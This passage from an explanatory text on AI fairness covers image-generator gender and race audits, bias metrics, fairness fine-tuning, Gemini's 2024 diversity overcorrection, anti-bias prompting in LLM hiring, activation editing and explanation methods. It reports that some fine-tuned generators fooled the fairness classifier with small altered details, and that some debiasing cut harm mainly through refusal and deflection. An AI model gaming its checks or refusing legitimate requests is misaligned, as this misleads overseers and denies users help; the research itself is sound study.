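Men appeared in 76.4% of the images. The choice of occupations doesn't explain this, because women's share of the 20 jobs averages about 50% in the US labour statistics that Gupta and Brown used.

| Model | Images showing men | Shortfall of women against the workforce, all 20 jobs | Same, ten traditionally female jobs | Average distance from a 50/50 split |
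|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points | 28.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points | 31.5 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points | 29.1 points |

The average shortfall of women was 20 to 31 points across all the jobs and reached 46 points only in the traditionally female ones. Gupta and Brown combine these averages into a single range of 20 to 46 points. The gap was larger in some individual jobs. Women make up 82% of US social workers but only 22% of those that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated. They make up 48% of scientists but between 1% and 18% of the generated ones.

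Bias did not fall steadily from one generation to the next, and SDXL was the most biased of the four models. The newest model is clearly closer than the oldest to the makeup of the workforce, but no closer to equal shares. For example, a generator that went from 50% to 87% women among nurses would match the real figure but move 37 points away from equal shares.

Choosing a workforce figure for comparison can also be hard. Gupta and Brown used 46% as the share of women among cleaners, a figure that averages janitors (about 29% women) and housekeepers (about 89%). The result can also depend on which country's statistics are used. *BAFIS* (2026), which studied prompts in English and German, found no more gender bias in the images than in German labour statistics, although earlier comparisons with US statistics had found more. The German categories did not exactly match the study's 151 occupations.

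A third possible reference is the training data. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) examined 1.8 million images of people at work from the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model exaggerated the data's gender imbalance in 56% of the occupations, matched it in 22% and reduced it in 22%. Balancing the data might therefore not balance the output.

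### How far to trust the labels

Gupta and Brown labelled their images with DeepFace, a program trained mainly on real photographs. One of the two researchers checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the program on 48. Because the sample was so small, the program's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%.

Even so, errors of this kind could not have created the main result. For the true split to be 50/50 while the program reported 76.4% men, it would have had to label more than half of all the women as men. If it instead mislabelled 4% of men and 4% of women, the true share of men would be

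(0.764 − 0.04) / (1 − 2 × 0.04) = 78.7%

so errors that affect both groups equally make an imbalance look smaller than it is.

Race is harder to label. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash put each face in one of five categories, and two researchers did the same for 300 of the images. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.79 between the two researchers and averaged 0.72 between each researcher and Gemini.

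Agreement was only 0.46 for the category Hispanic. Gemini often chose it for faces that the two people considered White, and they also disagreed with each other. Better software cannot fix this, because Hispanic people can have any appearance and a generated face has no ancestry to check. Findings about Hispanic people in image audits are therefore much less reliable than findings about Black people. Both programs also leave out people who are neither men nor women, or who belong to more than one race.

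### A score for the gap between groups

To compare models or training methods, researchers need one number per prompt. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, average the difference in frequency over every pair of groups:

bias = [ 2 / (K(K − 1)) ] × Σ |freq(i) − freq(j)|, summed over all pairs i < j

Here K is the number of groups and freq(i) is the share of images that show group i. With two groups, 80% men and 20% women give a score of 0.60. With four groups at 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, three of the six pairs differ by 0.60 and the other three don't differ, so the score is 0.30.

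The highest possible score is 2/K, which is 1 for two groups and 0.5 for four. The maximum falls as the number of groups rises because groups that are all missing from the images do not differ from one another. A race score of 0.42 across four groups is therefore closer to its maximum than a gender score of 0.67 across two. Even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 for gender on a sample of 60 images because of random variation.

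This formula treats equal shares as the ideal. Mucher and colleagues use a measure that accepts any reference mix, the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over all groups x

P is the mix of groups in the generated images, and Q is the reference mix. The result is the smallest share of the images that would have to show someone from a different group for P to match Q.

### Newer generators

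The Stable Diffusion models in the September comparison are old by now. In January 2026, Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested the versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 that were then current. Balestrio used four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable and generated 400 images per prompt with each model. These are the shares of women, again according to DeepFace:

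| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Pooling the two models gives 61.5% women, a mild imbalance that neither model has. An auditor who tested only the word "someone" would conclude that both models favour women. The prompts name no occupation, so the shares can't be compared with workforce figures, but they are far from any plausible reference.

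DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. It labelled none of Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian. Gemini's people had darker skin on average than GPT's, but Balestrio suggests that blush and warm lighting explain part of the difference, so measured skin tone is an uncertain guide to who appears in the images.

Mucher and colleagues tested Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell with 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname. Places and surnames are useful because the US census gives the racial mix for each, and US courts already accept them as evidence in discrimination cases. With 100 images per prompt, the average distance from the census was 0.31 for both Flux and Imagen and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion.

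Flux and Imagen score equally well on this measure, but their errors differ. Imagen produced only 172 images of people Gemini labelled as Black, the fewest of the three models, and it underrepresented Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. In a typical case, "a person from Baltimore", it showed far too many White people. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones. It showed a larger share of Asian people than the US population has, which would look less like an error if compared with the world's population.

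### How people look

A generator can show the right number of people from each group and still depict some groups worse. In all three of those models, images of Black people resembled one another more than images of other groups did, which may be a sign of stereotyping.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) examined attractiveness in 51,300 faces from 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. The prompts named a racial or national group, a sex or an occupation, and never mentioned looks. Two programs that predict human ratings of attractiveness scored White faces above Black faces in every generator.

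The programs might themselves be biased, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs of real people. In the photographs, scores for White and Black faces differed by 0.23 standard deviations on one program and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for generated faces. The generators thus seem to widen the gap. However, the programs' scores agree only moderately with people's ratings (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6).

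The same study provides rare evidence that generated faces affect how people judge others. In a simulated hiring task, 570 US adults rated job candidates shown with photographs. Those who first saw candidates with very attractive AI-generated faces later rated real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable, and advanced fewer of them to interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers chose generated faces that people had rated as highly attractive, so typical generated faces may have a smaller effect.

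### Training towards a target mix

Shen and colleagues developed what became a standard example of fairness training for images. The fairness limits on reward models apply to scores for text, whereas this method works on the pictures themselves. The developer chooses a target, such as half men and half women, and training repeats these steps:

1. Generate a batch of images from one prompt, for example 24 faces of electricians.
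2. Find the face in each image and estimate the probability that it belongs to each group.
3. Work out which images would have to change group for the batch to match the target at the lowest total cost. An image that already looks ambiguous costs less to change than a clear one.
4. Adjust the model so that those images move towards their assigned group, while all the images stay close to what the original model would have produced from the same random noise.

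In the third step, the method draws many random batches from the target mix instead of requiring an exact half. Suppose four images have estimated probabilities of being male of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. A random draw of four people from a balanced population contains at least one woman 15 times out of 16, and the last image is always the easiest to change into a woman, so it gets the target "woman" with a confidence of 15/16, or 94%. The first gets "man" with the same confidence, since it would have to change only if all four were women. The two in the middle get their targets with a confidence of 11/16, or 69%. Training ignores targets with a confidence below 80%, so this round changes only the last image and leaves the two middle ones for later.

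The full training objective adds three penalties:

L = L(target) + λ₁ × L(image) + λ₂ × L(face)

The first penalty is high when faces don't match their assigned groups. The second increases as each image moves further from the original model's version, but is weaker for faces that need to change. The third discourages faces unlike any in a collection of real photographs.

Adjusting the model is difficult because it builds an image in about 20 steps, each removing some noise from the previous result. An exact calculation of how each weight affects the final image multiplies the effects of these steps together, and the product grows out of control. When Shen and colleagues tried this calculation, 1,000 rounds of training achieved nothing. They got training to work by treating each step as if it were independent of the others, which makes the calculation less exact.

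They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others, using separate classifiers for the test. The table gives the average group gap:

| Training | Gender (maximum 1) | Race (maximum 0.5) | Gender and race combined (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race only | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

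Correcting gender alone left racial bias as high as before, and correcting race alone made the gender gap slightly larger. Joint training reduced both, and the images matched their prompts as well as the original model's did. But it also lowered the share of people over about 40, which it did not target, from 20% to 15%. When the researchers added a 25% target for this age group, its share rose to 24.8% and the other gaps stayed small. The method can therefore reach the mix that a developer specifies, but it may worsen imbalances in other traits.

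The effect was weaker for prompts unlike those in training, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." On 40 such prompts, the race score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

Some versions of the method also learned to fool the classifier by altering small details it relied on. Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and an image network, which removes the noise. Training the image network instead of the text encoder gave almost the same gender score (0.22 against 0.23) and kept the pictures closer to the originals. But some of its faces had poor skin texture, and some looked like one gender to people while the classifier reported the other. These flaws could be found only by looking at the pictures, not from the scores. Because of them, Shen and colleagues recommend training the text encoder.

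The method can also balance only categories that a classifier can tell apart. The researchers had to merge White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group, so "equal shares" meant a quarter each for that group, Black people, Indians and other Asians.

Retraining took about 48 hours on eight specialized chips, and changing the target means training again. Other methods make the target easier to change. Friedrich and colleagues' Fair Diffusion, from earlier in 2023, leaves the model unchanged and uses a table of occupations with known biases. When a prompt mentions one, the software picks a gender at random, with probabilities the user has set, and steers the image towards it. It does nothing for occupations missing from the table, which was one of Shen and colleagues' reasons for retraining. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) uses prompts to request a stated target mix. Mohammad and Bayazıt's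 2025 method adjusts the generator itself, but only some of its internal parts.

### Hidden prompt changes and Gemini

A company can also change who appears by rewriting the user's prompt. When someone types "a doctor", the product adds a randomly chosen description, such as "South Asian woman", and sends the longer prompt to the image model. This takes little work and has an immediate effect, but the user sees only the picture and doesn't know that the product changed the prompt.

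Adding terms for ethnic diversity to users' prompts is also the most likely explanation for Gemini's racially diverse historical images of February 2024. Morris (2024) reported in Fortune that Google paused the chatbot's image feature after users shared examples, including US Founding Fathers of colour. Other examples included Black Vikings and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post (2024) that Google might have been adding such terms. Google did not answer the newspaper's questions.

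Gemini also added diversity inconsistently. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked it for images of a beautiful woman, a social media influencer, an engineer and a teacher, among others, and got White people each time. Gemini was therefore adding diversity to historical scenes where it was inaccurate, but not to ordinary requests where it would have been harmless.

Google said Gemini's image generator sometimes overcompensated for diversity, according to the Associated Press. It promised extensive testing before restoring the feature but would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or inaccurate results. A rule that adds diversity to every picture of a soldier fails because it ignores the rest of the prompt. A retrained model could make the same error if it learned to show a balanced mix of people in every occupation and applied this to "a German soldier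 in 1943". With either method, the developer has to test prompts where the diversity target should not apply.

Gemini faced new accusations in August 2026, this time over text. A French comedian had noticed that Google's AI search summaries gave starkly different advice depending on the nationality in the question, according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026). *Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes* (Saliou, 2026) repeated and extended the experiment, an informal paired-input test, and reported racist bias in all three chatbots. The complaint was of ordinary prejudice, whereas critics in 2024 had complained of too much correction.

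### Which mix should a generator aim for?

An audit can show that 5% of generated surgeons are women without showing what the share should be. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, uses "bias" for the measured gap and reserves "fairness" for work that also sets a norm. Proposed norms include equal shares, shares that match the actual workforce, historical accuracy and what the user wants.

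Supporters of equal shares argue that a statistic about a group should not decide how a model depicts an individual. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) defend this principle in *FACT-OR-FAIR* for everyday requests that do not point to a particular group. Another argument concerns what viewers see. Mucher and colleagues imagine a pupil who asks a school's image generator for a lawyer and gets a White man six times in a row. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, so even a perfectly accurate generator would have a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of showing no Black lawyer in six pictures. Most pupils would learn that lawyers are not Black, even though the generator's statistics were correct.

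Equal shares are hard to define because they depend on the list of groups. Counting Latino people separately from White people, for example, would change each group's share from a quarter to a fifth.

Matching generated images to the workforce avoids this problem to some extent, because official statistics supply both the groups and their shares, and anyone can check the result. It also keeps real inequality visible. About 9% of US pilots are women, so a generator that showed equal numbers of male and female pilots would misrepresent the profession. But the makeup of a workforce reflects past discrimination, and images that copy that makeup may help preserve it.

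In the United States, a public body that required either mix could face a legal challenge. Mucher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court rejects racial balancing, which includes adjusting numbers to mirror the surrounding community. They add that forcing a company to meet demographic targets might count as compelled speech. They regard audits that only report the figures as legally safer. These objections concern government requirements, so they don't stop a company from choosing its own target.

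Historical accuracy has the clearest claim when a prompt names a real event or period. The picture then makes a factual statement, and a diverse group of Nazi soldiers misrepresents who they were. Huang and colleagues prove that a model cannot be fully accurate and fully even-handed on the same questions. If each question has k possible groups and the model gives the correct one in a share a of its answers, the evenness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

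g(a) = −[ a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a) / (k − 1)) ] / log k

With four groups, a model that is right 25% of the time can spread its answers evenly among them. A model that is right 70% of the time can score at most 0.68 for evenness, and one that is always right scores 0. This trade-off applies only when answers to the same question must be both accurate and even. A generator can depict the Founding Fathers accurately and still vary the lawyers it depicts, as long as it can distinguish the two kinds of request.

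The mix of people in generated images could also follow the user's wishes, since the user usually knows what the picture is for and the company doesn't. In 2024, some users reported getting people of other races even when they had explicitly asked for a White person, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*. Friedrich and colleagues add that letting users set the mix gives them back some of the control that a few large companies now hold. However, someone who types "a person" has expressed no wish about gender or race, and Balestrio's results show how extreme the default can be when nobody sets it deliberately.

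These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different prompts. An explicit request should normally come first, so a theatre that wants a Black George Washington for a poster should get one. If the prompt names a historical setting and the user hasn't specified who should appear, accuracy is the obvious choice. The positions do conflict on prompts such as "a lawyer", where showing groups equally and matching the workforce produce different mixes, and no measurement can decide between them. Mucher and colleagues leave that choice to the institutions that buy the software. One school district might want its pictures to match the local population, and another might want pupils to see a higher share of Black lawyers than the profession now has. Either district could audit a generator to check whether it produces the chosen mix.

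## Reducing bias without retraining

An employer that rents a finished model usually can't retrain it, but can still instruct it not to discriminate or have it check and rewrite its own answers. An employer that runs the model on its own computers can also edit the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

### Instructions not to discriminate

An anti-bias prompt is a sentence or paragraph added to a request. In a well-known version from 2023, the user tells the model that race, gender and age must not influence the decision, that favouring disadvantaged groups is as unacceptable as penalizing them, and that either would have legal consequences. In early paired-input tests with short scenarios or real résumés, such prompts nearly eliminated the gaps between groups.

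Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this success would hold under more realistic conditions. They took more than 100 real résumés of IT workers, gave each one names typical of Black and White men and women, and asked seven models whether to interview the candidate. Every request included one of four anti-bias prompts: a short reminder of discrimination law, the 2023 warning, an instruction to look for hidden assumptions, or a long statement on fair hiring.

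In the simple version of the test, racial gaps averaged 2 percentage points or less in all seven models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The average racial gap grew in every model, to between 2 and 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates. Gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller.

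No prompt worked best for every model. The short legal reminder left a racial gap of 1 point in GPT-4o but 11 points in Claude 4 Sonnet. The 2023 warning, which explicitly bans favouring disadvantaged groups, left a gap of 4 points in Mistral, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three prompts, but 11 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. An employer therefore can't rely on a prompt that worked on a different model.

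The format of the answer also mattered. When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding, their average racial gaps fell from 7–9 points to 0–4, although part of that change may come from the use of an older Claude model. The gaps rose again, to 5–8 points, when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (None of the stated reasoning they checked in biased conditions mentioned race or gender.)

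When so few candidates are selected, a small gap in percentage points can mean a large difference in their chances. With one of the prompts, GPT-4o chose 12.6% of the women and 6.3% of the men, a gap of 6.3 points that made a woman twice as likely as a man with the same résumé to get an interview.

Meta's careers page praises varied backgrounds, so Karvonen and Marks suspected that this language had biased the decisions. When they deleted it, gaps of similar size remained. Gaps in the same direction also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir.

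The direction matches that found in the larger hiring study by Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. Its aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White candidates, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In earlier field experiments, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants. A remedy designed to offset human employers' prejudice could therefore widen the gap in a model.

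Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). In the four open models, this line alone produced average gaps of 2 to 8 points in favour of applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college can also suggest prestige or a region, so the gaps alone don't prove that the models inferred race.

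### How concept editing works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. For example, moving along one direction changes how strongly the activations suggest a man or a woman. Concept editing changes the activations while the model runs, leaving its weights as they were, so that a chosen attribute no longer affects the output.

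Karvonen and Marks used a version called affine concept editing. For gender, it works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on texts about men and texts about women, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction in which the groups differ. Scale it so that numbers that vary a lot anyway don't dominate, and set its length to 1.
3. Find the midpoint between the two group averages along this direction.
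4. When the model reads a new résumé, shift every activation along the direction until it reaches the midpoint.

If v is the original activation, u the direction and b the midpoint, the edited activation is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u is the position of v along the direction.

Suppose the activation is a single number that averages 1 in texts about men and 3 in texts about women. The midpoint is 2. A résumé with a woman's name produces 2.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the edit gives

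2.8 − (2.8 − 2) = 2

The same résumé with a man's name might produce 1.3, which the edit also changes to 2, so the later steps of the calculation receive the same number for both versions. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the edit doesn't change the parts at right angles to the direction. If a second number represented years of experience, an activation of (2.8, 5) would become (2, 5).

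An older technique sets the position to 0 instead of the midpoint. In this example, 0 lies outside the range between the two averages, so the model would work with a value it seldom encounters. In early trials, the technique did little harm to two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What editing achieved and what it cost

Karvonen and Marks derived the race and gender directions from artificial scenarios, then applied the edits to the real résumés. The table shows the average racial gaps over the four anti-bias prompts, in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring Black candidates. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

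| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after editing | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the realistic tests, the edited models' average gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. Editing also reduced the college gaps to about 2 points or less. Because the race direction came from data unrelated to these colleges, this reduction is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the colleges.

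The gaps on some individual prompts were larger than the averages. With the prompt about hidden assumptions, the edited Gemma-3 12B still chose women 5.4 points more often than men. Another prompt produced a 3.2-point gap in favor of men, so the two partly cancelled out in the average.

Editing can also change how many candidates get an interview. When Gemma-3 12B was given Meta's details, it accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before editing, and 67% of all candidates afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But closing the gap alone should have left the acceptance rate between 48% and 59%, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient. In the simple test, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 percentage points.

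The experiment used no detailed job descriptions and covered only two races and two genders. An edit for race and gender is unlikely to remove the penalty for disabled candidates, which would need its own direction. Editing also requires access to a model's weights, so Karvonen and Marks could edit the four open models but not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, in which they had found gaps of 7 to 9 points. Customers of those three models depend on the providers to offer such an edit.

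### Asking a model to revise its answer

Self-revision needs no access to the weights. The model answers once, then receives its answer back with a request to remove any bias. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, took the instructions for this second step from psychological research on how people reduce their own prejudice. They turned five techniques into short procedures:

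- replace a stereotype with a fairer statement
- imagine a person who contradicts it
- look for details about the individual
- take the individual's point of view
- recall a positive encounter with someone from the group.

Raj and colleagues treat the procedures only as useful instructions. They don't suggest that a language model, which has no encounters to recall, reduces prejudice the way a person does.

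They compared several ways of delivering these procedures against eleven existing methods, using three models and five bias benchmarks. On every model, the two methods with the best average rank both used self-revision, one combined with extra training. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B, the newest of the three models. Self-Debias is an existing prompting method that doesn't use the psychological procedures, and FairSteer adjusts activations while the model runs.

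| Benchmark | Ideal | Unmodified | Self-Debias | Self-revision | FairSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, preference for stereotyped sentences | 50 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 47.7 | 65.3 |
| StereoSet, similar | 50 | 57.6 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 61.0 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| WinoBias, pronouns and occupations | 0 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
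| WinoGender, similar | 0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The five psychological procedures worked about equally well, so the choice between them seems to matter little. Self-Debias, which doesn't use these procedures, did almost as well on the two sentence tests. The procedures made a clearer difference with Llama 3.1 8B on ambiguous BBQ questions, where self-revision lowered the bias score from 7.4 to 2.3 and Self-Debias raised it to 11.1.

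Self-revision can also increase bias. Llama 3.3 70B was almost unbiased on disambiguated BBQ questions, with a score of 0.4, but revision raised it to 2.4, a statistically significant increase. Scores on three reasoning tests did not drop much. The main drawback is that the model has to run twice, which increased the 70-billion-parameter model's average response time from 7.2 to 14.6 seconds.

The gains were much smaller when Llama 3.1 8B wrote freely. Raj and colleagues had it complete sentences about how others regarded a person or what work the person did. Self-revision barely changed the overall share of negative descriptions, which fell from 10.7% to 10.3%. The share fell from 20.9% to 13.1% in sentences about how others regarded the person, but rose from 0.5% to 7.5% in sentences about work.

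In a second writing test, with 50 outputs per method, the methods that reduced harmful content most did so largely by making the model refuse or change the subject. Putting one of the procedures in the original prompt cut the harm score from 0.96 to 0.08 on a six-point scale, but the score for refusal and deflection rose from 0.10 to 1.90 out of 2. With self-revision alone, the model mostly kept answering, and the harm score fell only to between 0.76 and 0.88.

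FairSteer's poor results show that changing activations is not reliable in itself, but they don't show that Karvonen and Marks's edit would fail, since Raj and colleagues did not test it. They did test a method from *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026). It finds words that push a model strongly towards one group, traces the effect to particular neurons just before the output, and fixes those neurons at a constant value. Lin and colleagues reported that this made models fairer with little loss of ability, but in Raj and colleagues' comparison it scored worse than the unmodified model in 14 of 18 results. Researchers who re-create a rival method may not tune it as well as its inventors did, so the method's true performance could lie between the two sets of results.

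Prompts and self-revision both rely on the model's existing ability to avoid bias, which may be fragile. In *I Can Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity differed between biased and unbiased answers to ambiguous BBQ questions. In three small models, these neurons made up less than 2% of the parameters, but switching them off raised the share of biased answers above 95%. Switching off randomly chosen neurons in the same parts of the model lowered accuracy by only about a tenth.

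### The same stereotype in opposite words

An instruction or revision that works for one wording may fail for its mirror image. A model might reject the claim that men are more rational than women but accept that women are more emotional than men. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, call the difference in measured bias between positive and negative wordings the framing disparity:

framing disparity = bias with positive wording − bias with negative wording

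Across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, bias on ambiguous BBQ questions was on average about twice as large when the question was negative as when it was positive. For disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 on positive questions, a lean against the stereotype, and 28.1 on negative ones. The gap between them, called the framing disparity, is −41.4, though their average of 7.4 looks moderate.

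Wording can reverse which group a model favours. Lim and colleagues rewrote yes/no decisions so that "no" became the favourable answer. Gemma-3 12B favoured non-binary people over men in the original version and men over non-binary people in the rewritten one. The two effects were nearly equal in size, so an audit that averaged them would have found almost no bias.

Existing anti-bias prompts and self-revision methods usually lowered average bias, but they often left the gap between wordings (the framing disparity) in place and sometimes widened it on the yes/no decisions. Lim and colleagues' method has the model answer, restate the question in the opposite way, write a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revise its answer. On BBQ, this reduced average bias by 93% and the framing disparity by 92%.

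That test used only ambiguous questions, for which "unknown" is always correct, so a model can score well by being generally cautious as well as by being fair. The method also needs four model calls per question, so it may suit a few important decisions better than a busy chatbot.

### What an edit leaves behind

Attempts to delete bias from a model's internal numbers predate chatbots. In 2016, researchers removed a gender direction from word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words. Three years later, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the bias remained. Words stereotyped as female, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", were still close together, so a simple classifier could recover the association.

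The 2026 paper *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes edits that switched the gender encoded in Llama 2 7B's activations. Newly trained classifiers recovered the original gender 78% of the time from untouched activations and 63% of the time after the best edit. After the other edits they recovered it 89% to 99% of the time, so those edits had made the original gender easier to detect. The best edit also removed some information about the person's profession.

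An edit can succeed even if some information about race and gender remains in the model. Karvonen and Marks wanted only to stop race and gender from influencing interview decisions, and their edited models did make more equal decisions. But information that has no effect on one task might affect another. An employer that moves an edited model from screening résumés to writing performance reviews would need to test it again.

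### When groups should be treated differently

All these methods push a model towards treating groups alike, which is sometimes wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which has applied to men but not women. In another example, a clothing shop bans staff from wearing anything on their heads. The shop can refuse an exception for a baseball cap, but US law may require one for a hijab.

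Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions in eight sets. In half of the questions the correct answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Each set contains 1,000 questions of each kind. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between groups, and W the number on which it does so when it should treat them alike. Then

difference awareness = A / 1,000

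contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model with A = 600 and W = 200 scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. If an anti-bias prompt reduces A to 300 and W to 50, contextual awareness rises to 0.86, but difference awareness falls to 0.30. The model now makes fewer unjustified distinctions but misses most of the justified ones.

Wang and colleagues tried four anti-bias prompts on three of the larger models in their study. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to saying that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't have.

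Ordinary bias tests can miss this problem. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. However, four of the eight new question sets concern values, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts, and people who oppose affirmative action would disagree with the answers marked correct. The answers about law and other facts are harder to dispute, and the prompts lowered scores on most of those sets too.

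A model may fail such questions even though it can recognize the relevant difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that equal treatment is an easy fallback when a model has to spot a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. They instead have the model first decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answer the question.

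This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, ahead of self-revision and of prompts that only defined the two principles. Zhang and colleagues used only the questions about values, so the result may not extend to law or medicine. Even when they supplied the correct decision for the first step, the final answer did not always improve.

These studies of difference awareness tested prompts, not concept editing. Editing could do more damage because it changes the information the model works with, whereas a model can still go against an instruction when the facts clearly require it. If a patient's sex affects the right diagnosis, moving every activation to the midpoint between men and women could hide information the model needs. Wang and colleagues cite medical research in which models that didn't use race were worse at correcting racial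 disparities than models that did. The small losses on MMLU don't rule out such damage, because few general-knowledge questions depend on a person's race or sex.

The edit leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's owner can switch it on and off. A hospital could apply it when the model screens job applicants and leave it off when the same model helps diagnose patients.

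## Whether explanations reveal the real reasons for a decision

Even a model that passes every bias test will reject some people, and they will want to know why. Explanations are also supposed to expose bias that the tests missed, but they can do this only if they give the real reasons for a decision.

### Four explanations of one loan refusal

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and lends to anyone whose estimated chance is at least 50%. It refuses a woman whose estimate is 20%. Her credit score is 580, and her debt payments take 45% of her income. A typical applicant has a score of 680 and spends 25% of income on debt.

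Feature attribution divides the result among the inputs. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, change the inputs and record how the output responds. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. The weights are the explanation. SHAP uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value. It starts from a typical applicant, puts in the woman's own details one at a time, and averages each detail's effect over every possible order. With invented figures, the model's estimates might be:

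| | Typical debt | Her debt |
|---|---|---|
| Typical credit score | 80% | 50% |
| Her credit score | 60% | 20% |

The applicant's credit score lowers the estimate by 20 points if it is added before her debt and by 30 if it is added after, so its share is the average, 25 points. Her debt lowers the estimate by 30 points if it is added first and by 40 if it is added second, so its share is 35. Together they account for the whole 60-point difference between her estimate and a typical applicant's.

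A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. If a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, software searches for the most similar application that the model would approve. It might find that she would get the loan if her debt payments took 30% of her income. This helps someone who plans to apply again. But a credit score of 680 might also be enough, and which change counts as smaller depends on how the bank compares points of credit score with percentages of income.

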